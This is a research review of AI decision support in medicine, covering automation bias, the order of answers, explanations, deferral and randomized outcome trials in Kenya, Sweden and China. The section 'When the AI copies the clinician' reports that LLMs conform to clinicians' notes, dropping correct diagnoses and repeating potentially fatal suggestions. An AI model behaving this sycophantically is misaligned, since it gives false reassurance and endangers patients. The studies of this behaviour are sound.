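A clinician who works with a tool every day may see its advice thousands of times. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, 149 of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm. They separate the effects that a short trial mixes up:

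- Immediate effect = result on first use − result without the tool
- Habituation effect = result after repeated use − result on first use
- Overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose clinicians are right for 75% of patients without a tool and for 80% when they first use it. After some months they stop checking its advice, and their accuracy falls to 73%. The immediate effect is a gain of 5 points, the habituation effect is a loss of 7, and the overall effect is a loss of 2. A single-session experiment would measure only the gain of 5. Such an experiment could also underestimate a tool's benefit, if clinicians start out suspicious and gradually learn which advice to trust.

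A longer trial does not solve this if the AI is switched on and off at random from patient to patient. A clinician who has grown careless with the AI may also be careless in the cases without it. Accuracy without AI would then fall during the trial, making the tool look better than it is. Randomizing clinicians instead, as the Kenyan trial did, avoids this bias and measures the tool's overall effect. But comparing clinicians who always have the tool with clinicians who never do cannot separate the effect of first impressions from the effect of habits.

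Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some clinicians the tool throughout and others not at all, while the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. On any given date, researchers could compare new users with long-standing ones. They could also study the clinicians who stop, to see how well they work without the tool after getting used to it.

How often the AI is wrong in an experiment also affects how much people trust it. In the Lahore trial, half of the recommendations in one group contained an error, and in the mammography experiment 30% of the test suggestions were wrong. Someone who notices one of these errors has reason to distrust the rest. People using a tool that is wrong once in 50 cases get little practice at catching mistakes and rarely find one when they check. Automation bias could therefore be stronger in a clinic than in the experiments, even though the more accurate tool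 would cause less harm overall.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that early interactions with a system strongly shape how people use it later. Dratsch and colleagues used this effect by making the first ten AI suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility before the errors began. A clinician who sees an error on the first day might undervalue the tool for months.

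Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring, although it is indirect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from visits with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the physicians had probably not copied the AI's assessments wholesale. However, the notes could still contain occasional errors copied from the chatbot, and the two sets would also look alike if the physicians had ignored it.

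Practice does not guarantee that clinicians get better at judging an AI's advice. In a clinic, the outcome may arrive weeks later or never, and the clinician may not connect it with the advice. Most physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues still believed the labels even though they learned each result immediately, 60 times in a row. Wang and Baiocchi's design also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. Developers update LLMs often, so a clinician who has learned when to trust one version may have to learn again with the next.

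## Can the order of work, explanations or warnings improve the pair?

Hospitals can choose when an AI's answer appears, what comes with it, and whether it appears at all. Researchers have recommended many of these choices but tested few. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly offered remedies as design principles and did not pool evidence that they work. Individual experiments are more informative, and several contradict designers' expectations. A remedy that makes clinicians trust all advice more, or all advice less, only replaces under-reliance with automation bias or the reverse.

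### Who answers first

A clinician who reads the AI's answer before thinking about the case may anchor on it, which means staying close to the first answer they see. The argument for having clinicians write down their own diagnosis first is that they then have something to compare with the AI's, but this adds a step for every patient.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in training. In both orders, the customized GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before comparing its answer with the physician's. The scores covered the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps.

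| Arrangement | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources | 75% | – |
| Physician first, AI as second opinion | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI as first opinion, then physician | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The 87% for AI alone is the average of the model's scores, while the 90% in the paper's abstract is the median (the middle score), rounded from 89.5%. By either figure, AI alone scored slightly higher than the physicians who used it, though the difference could be due to chance. Both orders therefore produced augmentation but showed no synergy.

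The 3-point advantage for AI first could also be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6), since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice, the score for these decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw it but fell in 12, so the advice could also do harm.

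Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gains, because ordinary GPT-4 had given physicians almost no benefit on the same cases in the 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues. But physicians in the newer trial were also told to paste the whole case into the model, so nobody did worse for asking a poor question. They also had more experience with generative AI, as only about 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The side-by-side comparison may have mattered less than its designers hoped, since it was optional for physicians who saw the AI first, and they scored at least as well as the others.

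A study led by Columbia University supports the opposite order. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians diagnose photographs of skin. Everyone answered twice. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's answer and again afterward. Others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department.

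Order made no clear difference to final accuracy in either group. The argument for answering before seeing the AI's answer is based on deference. Xu and colleagues labelled participants deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was also right. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer and an LLM's explanation first than when they answered first.

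That 19-point figure is uncertain because it represents only three or four people. The study divided its 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 in each. The label is also crude, because a physician could receive it without deferring to the AI. Without AI, these physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and each saw two or three cases where the AI was wrong. A physician with that success rate who ignored the AI would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time.

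The two studies can be reconciled, because deferring to an AI raises a physician's score when the AI diagnoses more accurately than the physician, and lowers it on the cases that the AI gets wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model scored 12 points above the unaided physicians and its advice contained no planted errors, so an order that encouraged deference would have looked good there. A hospital concerned about rare but dangerous errors could reasonably prefer the physician to answer first, even if the average score were a little lower.

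### When the AI copies the clinician

An LLM generates its reply from everything in the conversation, so if the physician answers first, their diagnoses can influence an analysis that is supposed to be independent. Training probably adds to this effect, because developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to favour replies that agree with them.

Everett and colleagues noticed the problem in the transcripts and examined 58 cases, 29 from each group. The model's instructions were to finish its own analysis first. But when it had received the physician's answer, its "independent" list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% for lists it had produced without seeing any answer. Its next steps overlapped completely with the physician's in 52% of cases when it had received the answer and 24% when it had not. The size of the effect is uncertain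 because the researchers decided on this check after seeing the transcripts and the 58 cases came from only two vignettes.

In the group that answered first, 97% of physicians said that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. But agreement from a model that has just been given the physician's answer is a much weaker reason for confidence than agreement from an independent colleague, and the physician can't tell from the screen whether the AI's agreement is independent.

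Newer models also move their answers towards the clinician's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen on 61 published cases. Each model received the case alone and then with written notes from a simulated clinician. When the notes came from an expert clinician, the share of runs in which the model and the expert had three or more diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

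Expert notes that contained the correct diagnosis made the models list it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because the models copied it. When the notes omitted it, the models listed it 5.4 points less often than they did alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's mistaken next steps that expert raters thought could kill a patient.

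The simplest remedy is to run the model on the case before it receives the clinician's answer. Lopez and colleagues recommend this "model-first" order for models that conform easily. Software could store the model's result until the clinician has answered, so that neither influences the other. This would take no more of the clinician's time than answering first already does.

A clinician can also tell the model that they are unsure. When GPT-5 ran without extra reasoning, misleading notes reduced the share of its lists that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Stating that the clinician was not confident eliminated this drop, and the model still benefited from expert notes. However, the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

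Another method is to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, on average, and kept 73% of the helpful ones. It uses more computing, but no more of the clinician's time.

Choosing a model that changes its answer less readily is a less attractive remedy. When a simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o always switched to it, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with extra reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction in only just over a quarter of cases. A model like this gives a hospital a more independent opinion but is less useful for discussing a case. All of these tests used simulated clinicians, so they don't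 show how much the remedies would improve a real clinician's decisions.

### What an explanation adds

An explanation helps a clinician catch an error only if it looks less convincing when the answer is wrong. LLM explanations often don't, because a model asked to justify a diagnosis can produce reasons for a wrong one too. In the study by Xu and colleagues, one model classified the skin image and GPT-4V then wrote the reasons. When the first model misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V cited an uneven shape, border and colour. These are signs of melanoma, but unusual moles can have them too. A layperson who doesn't know that may treat the explanation as further evidence of melanoma.

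Laypeople decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's advice.

| What came with the advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the areas the model relied on | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
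| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. The LLM explanation made each AI error more harmful than the bare prediction did, but it still raised average accuracy the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction, because the AI was right in 10 of every 12 cases. If the effects in the table stayed the same with a less accurate AI, the LLM explanation would do worse than the bare prediction once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

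Physicians in the study had the harder task of naming the skin disease. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the LLM explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the 8.1-point difference could be due to chance (−4.4 to 20.7).

Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Columbia DBMI describes their expertise as a firewall, but their accuracy without AI was only 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice, because the students deferred to the AI more often. The LLM explanations did help physicians in one way, by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy than it was without AI. This could help them decide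 when to ask a colleague.

Specialists may get more from explanations that use their own diagnostic terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. The improvement was small, and 20 dermatologists did worse with explanations while 34 did better. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations also raised dermatologists' trust and confidence, which is useful only when the AI is right.

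Other experiments are less encouraging. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) note in *From model failure to system harm* that image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians in the study that showed 457 of them a biased model. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLM explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

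### Sources and lists of options

Links to sources ought to work better than fluent explanations, because a clinician can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, an LLM tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The 46 participants, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, each answered 16 questions. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether each cited source supported them, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

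The sources carried real information. CORA was right on 93% of questions when most raters found a source that supported its answer, and on 66% when they did not. But physicians put too much faith in a source that seemed to fit:

| | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

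The 35% is only 8 of 23 decisions. The physicians also judged the sources themselves, and a physician CORA had already partly persuaded might have judged a source more generously. No physician saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study can't show how much of the effect the sources caused. It does show that a citation is a poor safeguard when clinicians check only whether it looks relevant.

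A different approach is to make the advice less prescriptive, so that clinicians have to think for themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians, using complex sepsis cases for which the AI's advice was often poor. The physicians saw one recommended treatment, a list of options to consider or a list of options to avoid. Experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

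The results went against the theory. Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider, 42.9% with options to avoid and 47.1% without AI. They did clearly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid, but its advantage over no AI could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

If physicians had always followed the single recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. They did much better by adjusting poor advice, for example by choosing a neighbouring dose of fluids or of drugs that raise blood pressure. Some participants wrote that a recommendation they disagreed with made them think harder about the patient, while others found several conflicting options confusing. One clear recommendation may be easier to challenge than several options, at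 least for specialists who know the treatment well.

### Warnings about accuracy

A warning is supposed to show clinicians which answers to check, since they have no time to check them all. The Lahore team followed its trial of planted errors with a randomized trial of accuracy reminders and colour-coded confidence signals, which involves 72 physicians and six vignettes, three of them with planted errors. The sound and flawed vignettes have to be scored separately, because a signal that made physicians suspicious of everything would raise their scores on the flawed cases and lower them on the sound ones, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

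A confidence signal also makes mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong for 10 of 100 patients, and the signal turns red for 6 of those 10 and for 18 of the other 90. Three-quarters of the red signals would be false alarms, and clinicians would learn to ignore them. The other 4 errors would show green, and a clinician may check those less carefully than if there were no signal.

*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that real confidence estimates have this weakness. Models rarely decline to answer where it matters clinically, and their confidence can look accurate on average but be badly wrong for uncommon conditions, where a clinician would most want a warning.

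### Choosing which cases get advice

A hospital can withhold doubtful advice instead of warning clinicians about it, or divide the cases so that the AI decides some and clinicians decide the rest. For a given kind of case, let *p* be the chance that only the AI is right and *q* the chance that only the clinician is right. As before, *a* is the share of correct advice that clinicians adopt when they would otherwise be wrong, and *m* is the share of their own correct answers that they abandon because of bad advice.

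- If either may decide: give the case to the AI when *p* > *q*, and otherwise to the clinician.
- If the clinician must decide: show the advice when *a* × *p* > *m* × *q*, and otherwise withhold it.

The physicians who used CORA adopted 64.3% of the correct advice they needed and abandoned 35.4% of their own correct answers when CORA was wrong. The table applies those rates to invented figures for 100 routine and 100 unusual cases. The last two rows show the change in correct answers compared with the clinician alone.

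| | 100 routine cases | 100 unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 20 | 4 |
| Only the clinician right | 5 | 16 |
| Change if the clinician sees the advice | +11.1 | −3.1 |
| Change if the AI decides | +15 | −12 |

Showing the advice every time gives 8 more right answers across the 200 patients. Withholding it in the unusual cases raises the gain to about 11. Letting the AI decide the routine cases and the clinician the unusual ones raises it to 15, because no clinician can then overrule the AI when it is right about a routine case. Breast screening in which software alone clears low-risk mammograms comes closest to this last arrangement.

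These rules require knowing *p* and *q* before knowing the right answer. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, used the model's uncertainty to choose which patients to send to a human expert. When checking stored chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs, their method sent 36% of patients to the expert, while a method that ignored uncertainty had to send 69% to reach the same F1 score.

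Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, trained a second model, the auditor, to identify and withhold predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain. They tested it on emergency department records from two US hospitals, with simulated clinicians. These clinicians accepted the AI's warnings for all elderly or severely ill patients and for a fifth of most others, and acted as usual when the auditor withheld a prediction. When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians using the AI with an auditor did better than clinicians alone.

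When the model deferred to them, clinicians did not decide as they did without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the experiment on acute respiratory failure, replaced wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". On the same kinds of decision, treatment accuracy was 62% without AI, 50% with the wrong predictions and 55% with the message. The 7-point difference between the message and no AI could be due to chance. But clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments with the message and 31% without AI, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

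This happened under favourable conditions. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so they caught every wrong prediction, which no real auditor could do. The clinicians also had to confirm they understood the message before continuing. They still saw the AI's predictions for other possible causes of the illness, and may have given those causes more attention. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants regained most of the accuracy they had lost to wrong predictions, but physicians regained only 2 of the 10 points they had lost.

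The second rule therefore needs another term. If *d* is the share of right answers that clinicians lose because of the message itself, a hospital should withhold advice only when showing it would cost more:

- Withhold the advice when (*m* × *q*) − (*a* × *p*) > *d*.

Showing the advice in the unusual cases above reduces right answers by about 3 per 100. If the message reduced them by 7, as it may have done in the experiment, showing even poor advice would be better than announcing that there is none. Practice might reduce *d*, since experienced users of decision support lost no accuracy. But that group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, which could explain the difference.

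### The cost in time

Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent an average of 631 seconds on a case when the AI went first and 688 when they went first. Excluding six participants who didn't follow the instructions raises the second figure to 723. In the 2024 trial, physicians without GPT-4 averaged 565 seconds per case on the same cases. The comparison is rough because the physicians were different, but it suggests that the AI-first order adds about a minute per case and the physician-first order two minutes or more. Two extra minutes per patient would add an hour to the day of a clinician who sees 30 patients.

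That time is probably best spent giving the model the whole case, since both arrangements that raised physicians' scores included this step. Clinicians don't need to paste the case in if the software reads the record itself, as AI Consult does in Kenya. The evidence that answering first protects physicians from the AI's errors is too thin to justify an extra hour a day, though two minutes may be worth spending on a decision that could kill the patient. If a hospital does ask clinicians to answer first, it should hide their answer from the model until the model has given its own, because otherwise the model may just repeat their opinion.

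Longer explanations take time to read and have not reliably helped physicians reject wrong advice. A single clear recommendation did at least as well as the longer lists in the sepsis experiment, where physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. Withholding advice saves reading time, but a hospital would first have to check that its own staff don't take missing advice to mean that the patient needs no treatment.

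## Do gains on test cases reach patients?

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, was one of the first randomized trials to test whether an LLM adviser improves patients' outcomes as well as what clinicians write down.

Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda Health's 16 clinics. Of the 103 clinical officers, 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided whether any problems counted as treatment failure. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which officers had the AI.

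Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the AI and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw odds ratio, which pools all the patients, is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560), or 1.08. But the trial randomized officers, who work at particular clinics, so the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw comparison makes the AI look worse than it is.

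The invented figures below show how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) |

Failures are less common with AI in each clinic but more common with AI overall, because two-thirds of the AI patients went to the clinic with more failures. Comparing patients within each clinic would give odds ratios of 0.74 and 0.80.

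Something similar probably happened in Kenya, since the estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so results may vary more between clinics than this suggests. The main analysis also adjusted for the clinical officer, but no officer worked in both groups, so the model can't compare the same officer with and without AI. This adjustment mainly stops a few busy officers with unusual results from dominating the total.

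If treatment fails for 20 in 1,000 patients without AI, an odds ratio of 0.77 means it fails for about 16 with AI, with an interval from 11 to 22. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.49, just outside the interval. The result is therefore evidence against AI halving failures or increasing them by much more than a tenth. It is compatible with no effect and with a fall of 40%.

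Agweyu and colleagues used a second model to express the result as 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. They conclude that any benefit is "probably modest". That fits the best estimate, but the range includes a much larger benefit, since 13 fewer would be well over half of all failures. Even the best estimate would be good value if it were real. It amounts to one failure avoided for every 200 patients, which at 4 cents of AI model use per consultation comes to $8 per failure avoided, before the costs of building and running the software.

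The trial is less informative about serious harm. The abstract describes the AI as safe, and independent reviewers did not attribute any death or hospitalization to it. But only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized. The odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the AI could have cut the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubled them. The article cautions against treating the result as proof of equal safety.

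### Better notes, much the same treatment

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. Officers with AI had higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36), their treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) and the completeness of the note (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27). The differences are clear, but officers could copy the AI's text into the notes.

The trial found no clear improvement in specific treatment decisions, which are harder to improve by copying text. Officers with AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly (0.86, 0.48 to 1.55), to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it. They did not identify more malnourished children either. The intervals are wide, so useful gains are possible, but there is no sign that the better-written plans changed these decisions. Officers with AI recorded slightly fewer people as at risk of type 2 diabetes.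 Agweyu and colleagues suggest this is because the AI had recognised some people as already diabetic.

Antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, a saving nearly four times the cost of running the model. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, so it needs confirming.

The gap between notes and outcomes is partly due to the kind of illness these clinics treat. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up regardless of what the officer writes. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that with so many self-limiting conditions, even a real improvement in reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure.

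Two weeks is also a short follow-up, so the trial's main result could miss the tool's most important benefit. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought had a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate, Njeri listened to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Without the alert, Njeri says, the child "would have just gone home". If his cold had then cleared up within 14 days, the trial would probably have counted his treatment as a success, even though the defect had been missed.

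### What officers did with the red alerts

The panel examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert, which signals a critical concern. It rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision clinically justified in only 284 cases.

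Officers refused only 232 times, so most of the other 716 decisions must have been full or partial acceptances. Even if the panel faulted every refusal and every full acceptance, at least 289 of the decisions it faulted were partial acceptances. Few of the recommendations were unsafe, so in most of those 289 cases the officer must have left out something worth doing. Physicians in the NOHARM experiment also left out worthwhile parts of GPT-5.4's advice, but they had no patient in front of them.

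The panel worked from records, and an officer may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down, such as a drug that was out of stock or a test the patient couldn't afford. The review also didn't measure false reassurance, because it covered only red alerts and would have missed a dangerous plan that got a green light.

If clinicians follow a tool's advice only partly, a trial could miss much of the tool's potential benefit. Suppose that following the advice fully would prevent half of all treatment failures and that following it partly would prevent none. If officers followed it fully a fifth of the time, failures would fall by only a tenth, from 20 to 18 per 1,000. The trial was far too small to detect a drop of that size.

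Officers had earlier been more willing to take bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024, when officers had to press a button to get advice. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, 37 of which raised major concerns. In 67 of the 115 (58%), some or all of that advice reached the final notes. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of the 1,469 consultations, even though reviewers found nearly all the advice consistent with local guidelines. In 118 cases, the advice reduced or removed a risk in the officer's original notes. Follow-up found no patients injured by the potentially harmful advice.

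### The earlier study in the same clinics

A year before the trial's results appeared, a larger study at Penda Health had looked more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians judged the care from clinical records and found that clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

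The earlier study's design is weaker than the trial's. Korom and colleagues call it a quality improvement study with "cluster-assigned" groups, and Penda kept adjusting the tool during an initial period. Penda then promoted the tool to clinicians, after which the effect grew, so the result reflects both the software and the campaign. Several authors worked at Penda and others at OpenAI, which supplied the model. The later trial also had authors from Penda, but none from OpenAI. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and its sponsor was PATH, a global health nonprofit. NPR reports that PATH's chief AI officer is working to introduce the tool elsewhere.

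The two studies conflict less than it appears from their headlines. In follow-up calls for the earlier one, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. In both studies, the difference between groups slightly favoured the AI but could be due to chance, and the clear gains were in the records.

The earlier study also shows that errors identified on paper are only loosely related to measured harm. It reports one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits with AI, a fall of 7.2 percentage points. If that was a 13% relative reduction, physicians must have found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI. In the trial, by contrast, treatment failed for 2% of patients. The trial's panel considered only problems that surfaced during follow-up, so it would seldom have seen an error that caused no noticeable trouble within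 two weeks.

Korom and colleagues found a 13% reduction in treatment errors when physicians graded the visits and a 22% reduction when GPT-4.1 did. A model may rate notes more highly when another model helped to write them, which is a reason for caution about any study in which an LLM is the only judge.

Officers in the trial's control group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial began, because Penda had introduced the first version in February 2024. If so, the trial measured the benefit of continued access, which could be smaller than the benefit compared with officers who had never used such a tool.

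### Breast screening has larger trials

Swedish researchers have tested AI in mammography on a larger scale than anyone has tested an LLM adviser. In the MASAI trial, they randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists without AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the software sent about 90% of examinations in the AI group to one radiologist and the rest to two. This reduced the average number of readings per woman from 2 to about 1.1 and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

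Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results, covering 105,915 women, in January 2026. Over two years, doctors diagnosed interval cancers in 82 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end, an 18% increase, is just within the 20% limit that the researchers had set as acceptable, so the AI arrangement passed. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes it as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses.

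The MASAI result looks statistically similar to the Kenyan result of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08). Both estimates favour the AI, and both intervals include 1. MASAI counts as a success and the Kenyan trial as a disappointment because they had different criteria for success. MASAI had to show that screening with roughly half the reading was not appreciably worse, while the Kenyan trial had to show that adding an AI adviser made care better. Consultations in Kenya took a median of 11 minutes with or without the AI, so there was no saved work to make equal outcomes worthwhile.

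MASAI's radiologists also found more cancers with AI, 338 compared with 262. But the 76 extra cancers found at screening were accompanied by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have caused problems. The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is hard to interpret for the same reason, since every extra cancer found at screening raises the figure whether or not finding it helped the woman. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), which is encouraging, but the researchers present these counts as descriptive rather than as a statistical test. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

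Other studies of routine screening also found more cancers with AI than without it. The table includes AI-STREAM, a Korean study that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews, and the German study of Vara MG. Of the four studies, only MASAI randomized women.

| Study | Reading with AI | Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | AI sorts examinations to one or two radiologists and marks findings | Two radiologists | 6.4 and 5.0 |
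| Spanish trial | AI alone clears low-risk examinations, two radiologists with AI read the rest | Two radiologists | 7.3 and 6.3 |
| AI-STREAM, Korea | One radiologist with AI | One radiologist | 5.7 and 5.0 |
| Vara MG, Germany | Two radiologists, at least one of whom may use AI | Two radiologists | 6.7 and 5.7 |

MASAI's results do not justify expecting an LLM adviser to do as well. Much of the trial's benefit came from sorting mammograms, which saves work without anyone having to accept advice. A radiologist also answers one narrow question, whether the images are suspicious enough to call the woman back, and a biopsy soon shows whether the answer was right. A clinical officer may see a child with a rash and then an adult with chest pain, and the outcome depends on the tests available, the price of the drugs and whether the patient takes them. MASAI has limits even within screening, as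 ecancer notes, because it used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were at least moderately experienced.

### Alerts and advice in hospitals

Hospital patients are sicker, so changes in care are more likely to show up in their outcomes. Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomized 77 Chinese hospitals with 21,603 stroke patients. In 38 of the hospitals, doctors received AI analysis of brain scans, a classification of the stroke's cause and evidence-based treatment recommendations. Within three months, 2.9% of their patients had another stroke, had a heart attack or died of vascular disease, compared with 3.9% in the other hospitals (hazard ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.93). A hazard ratio compares how fast events happen in two groups. The difference lasted a year, but rates of disability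 and death from any cause did not clearly differ.

This is the best evidence so far that an AI adviser can improve patients' outcomes, and it reverses the pattern seen in Kenya. Doctors with the AI delivered only slightly more of the recommended care than doctors without it (91.4% against 89.8%), but their patients had about a quarter fewer vascular events. Perhaps the extra care went to the patients who needed it most, or the advice improved something not covered by the quality score. Differences between hospitals could also have contributed. BMJ Group lists these among the trial's limitations, along with differences in outpatient care after discharge, and names a technology company among the trial's funders.

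*Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* reviews a randomized trial with a similarly puzzling result. Software recalculated the risk of a blood clot for 19,785 hospital patients every six hours, or whenever new information arrived, and texted doctors about those at high risk. Clots fell by 46%, or about 2 fewer per 1,000 patients. According to the review, the share of patients who received preventive treatment did not rise, although doctors used more compression devices and somewhat more intensive drug treatment.

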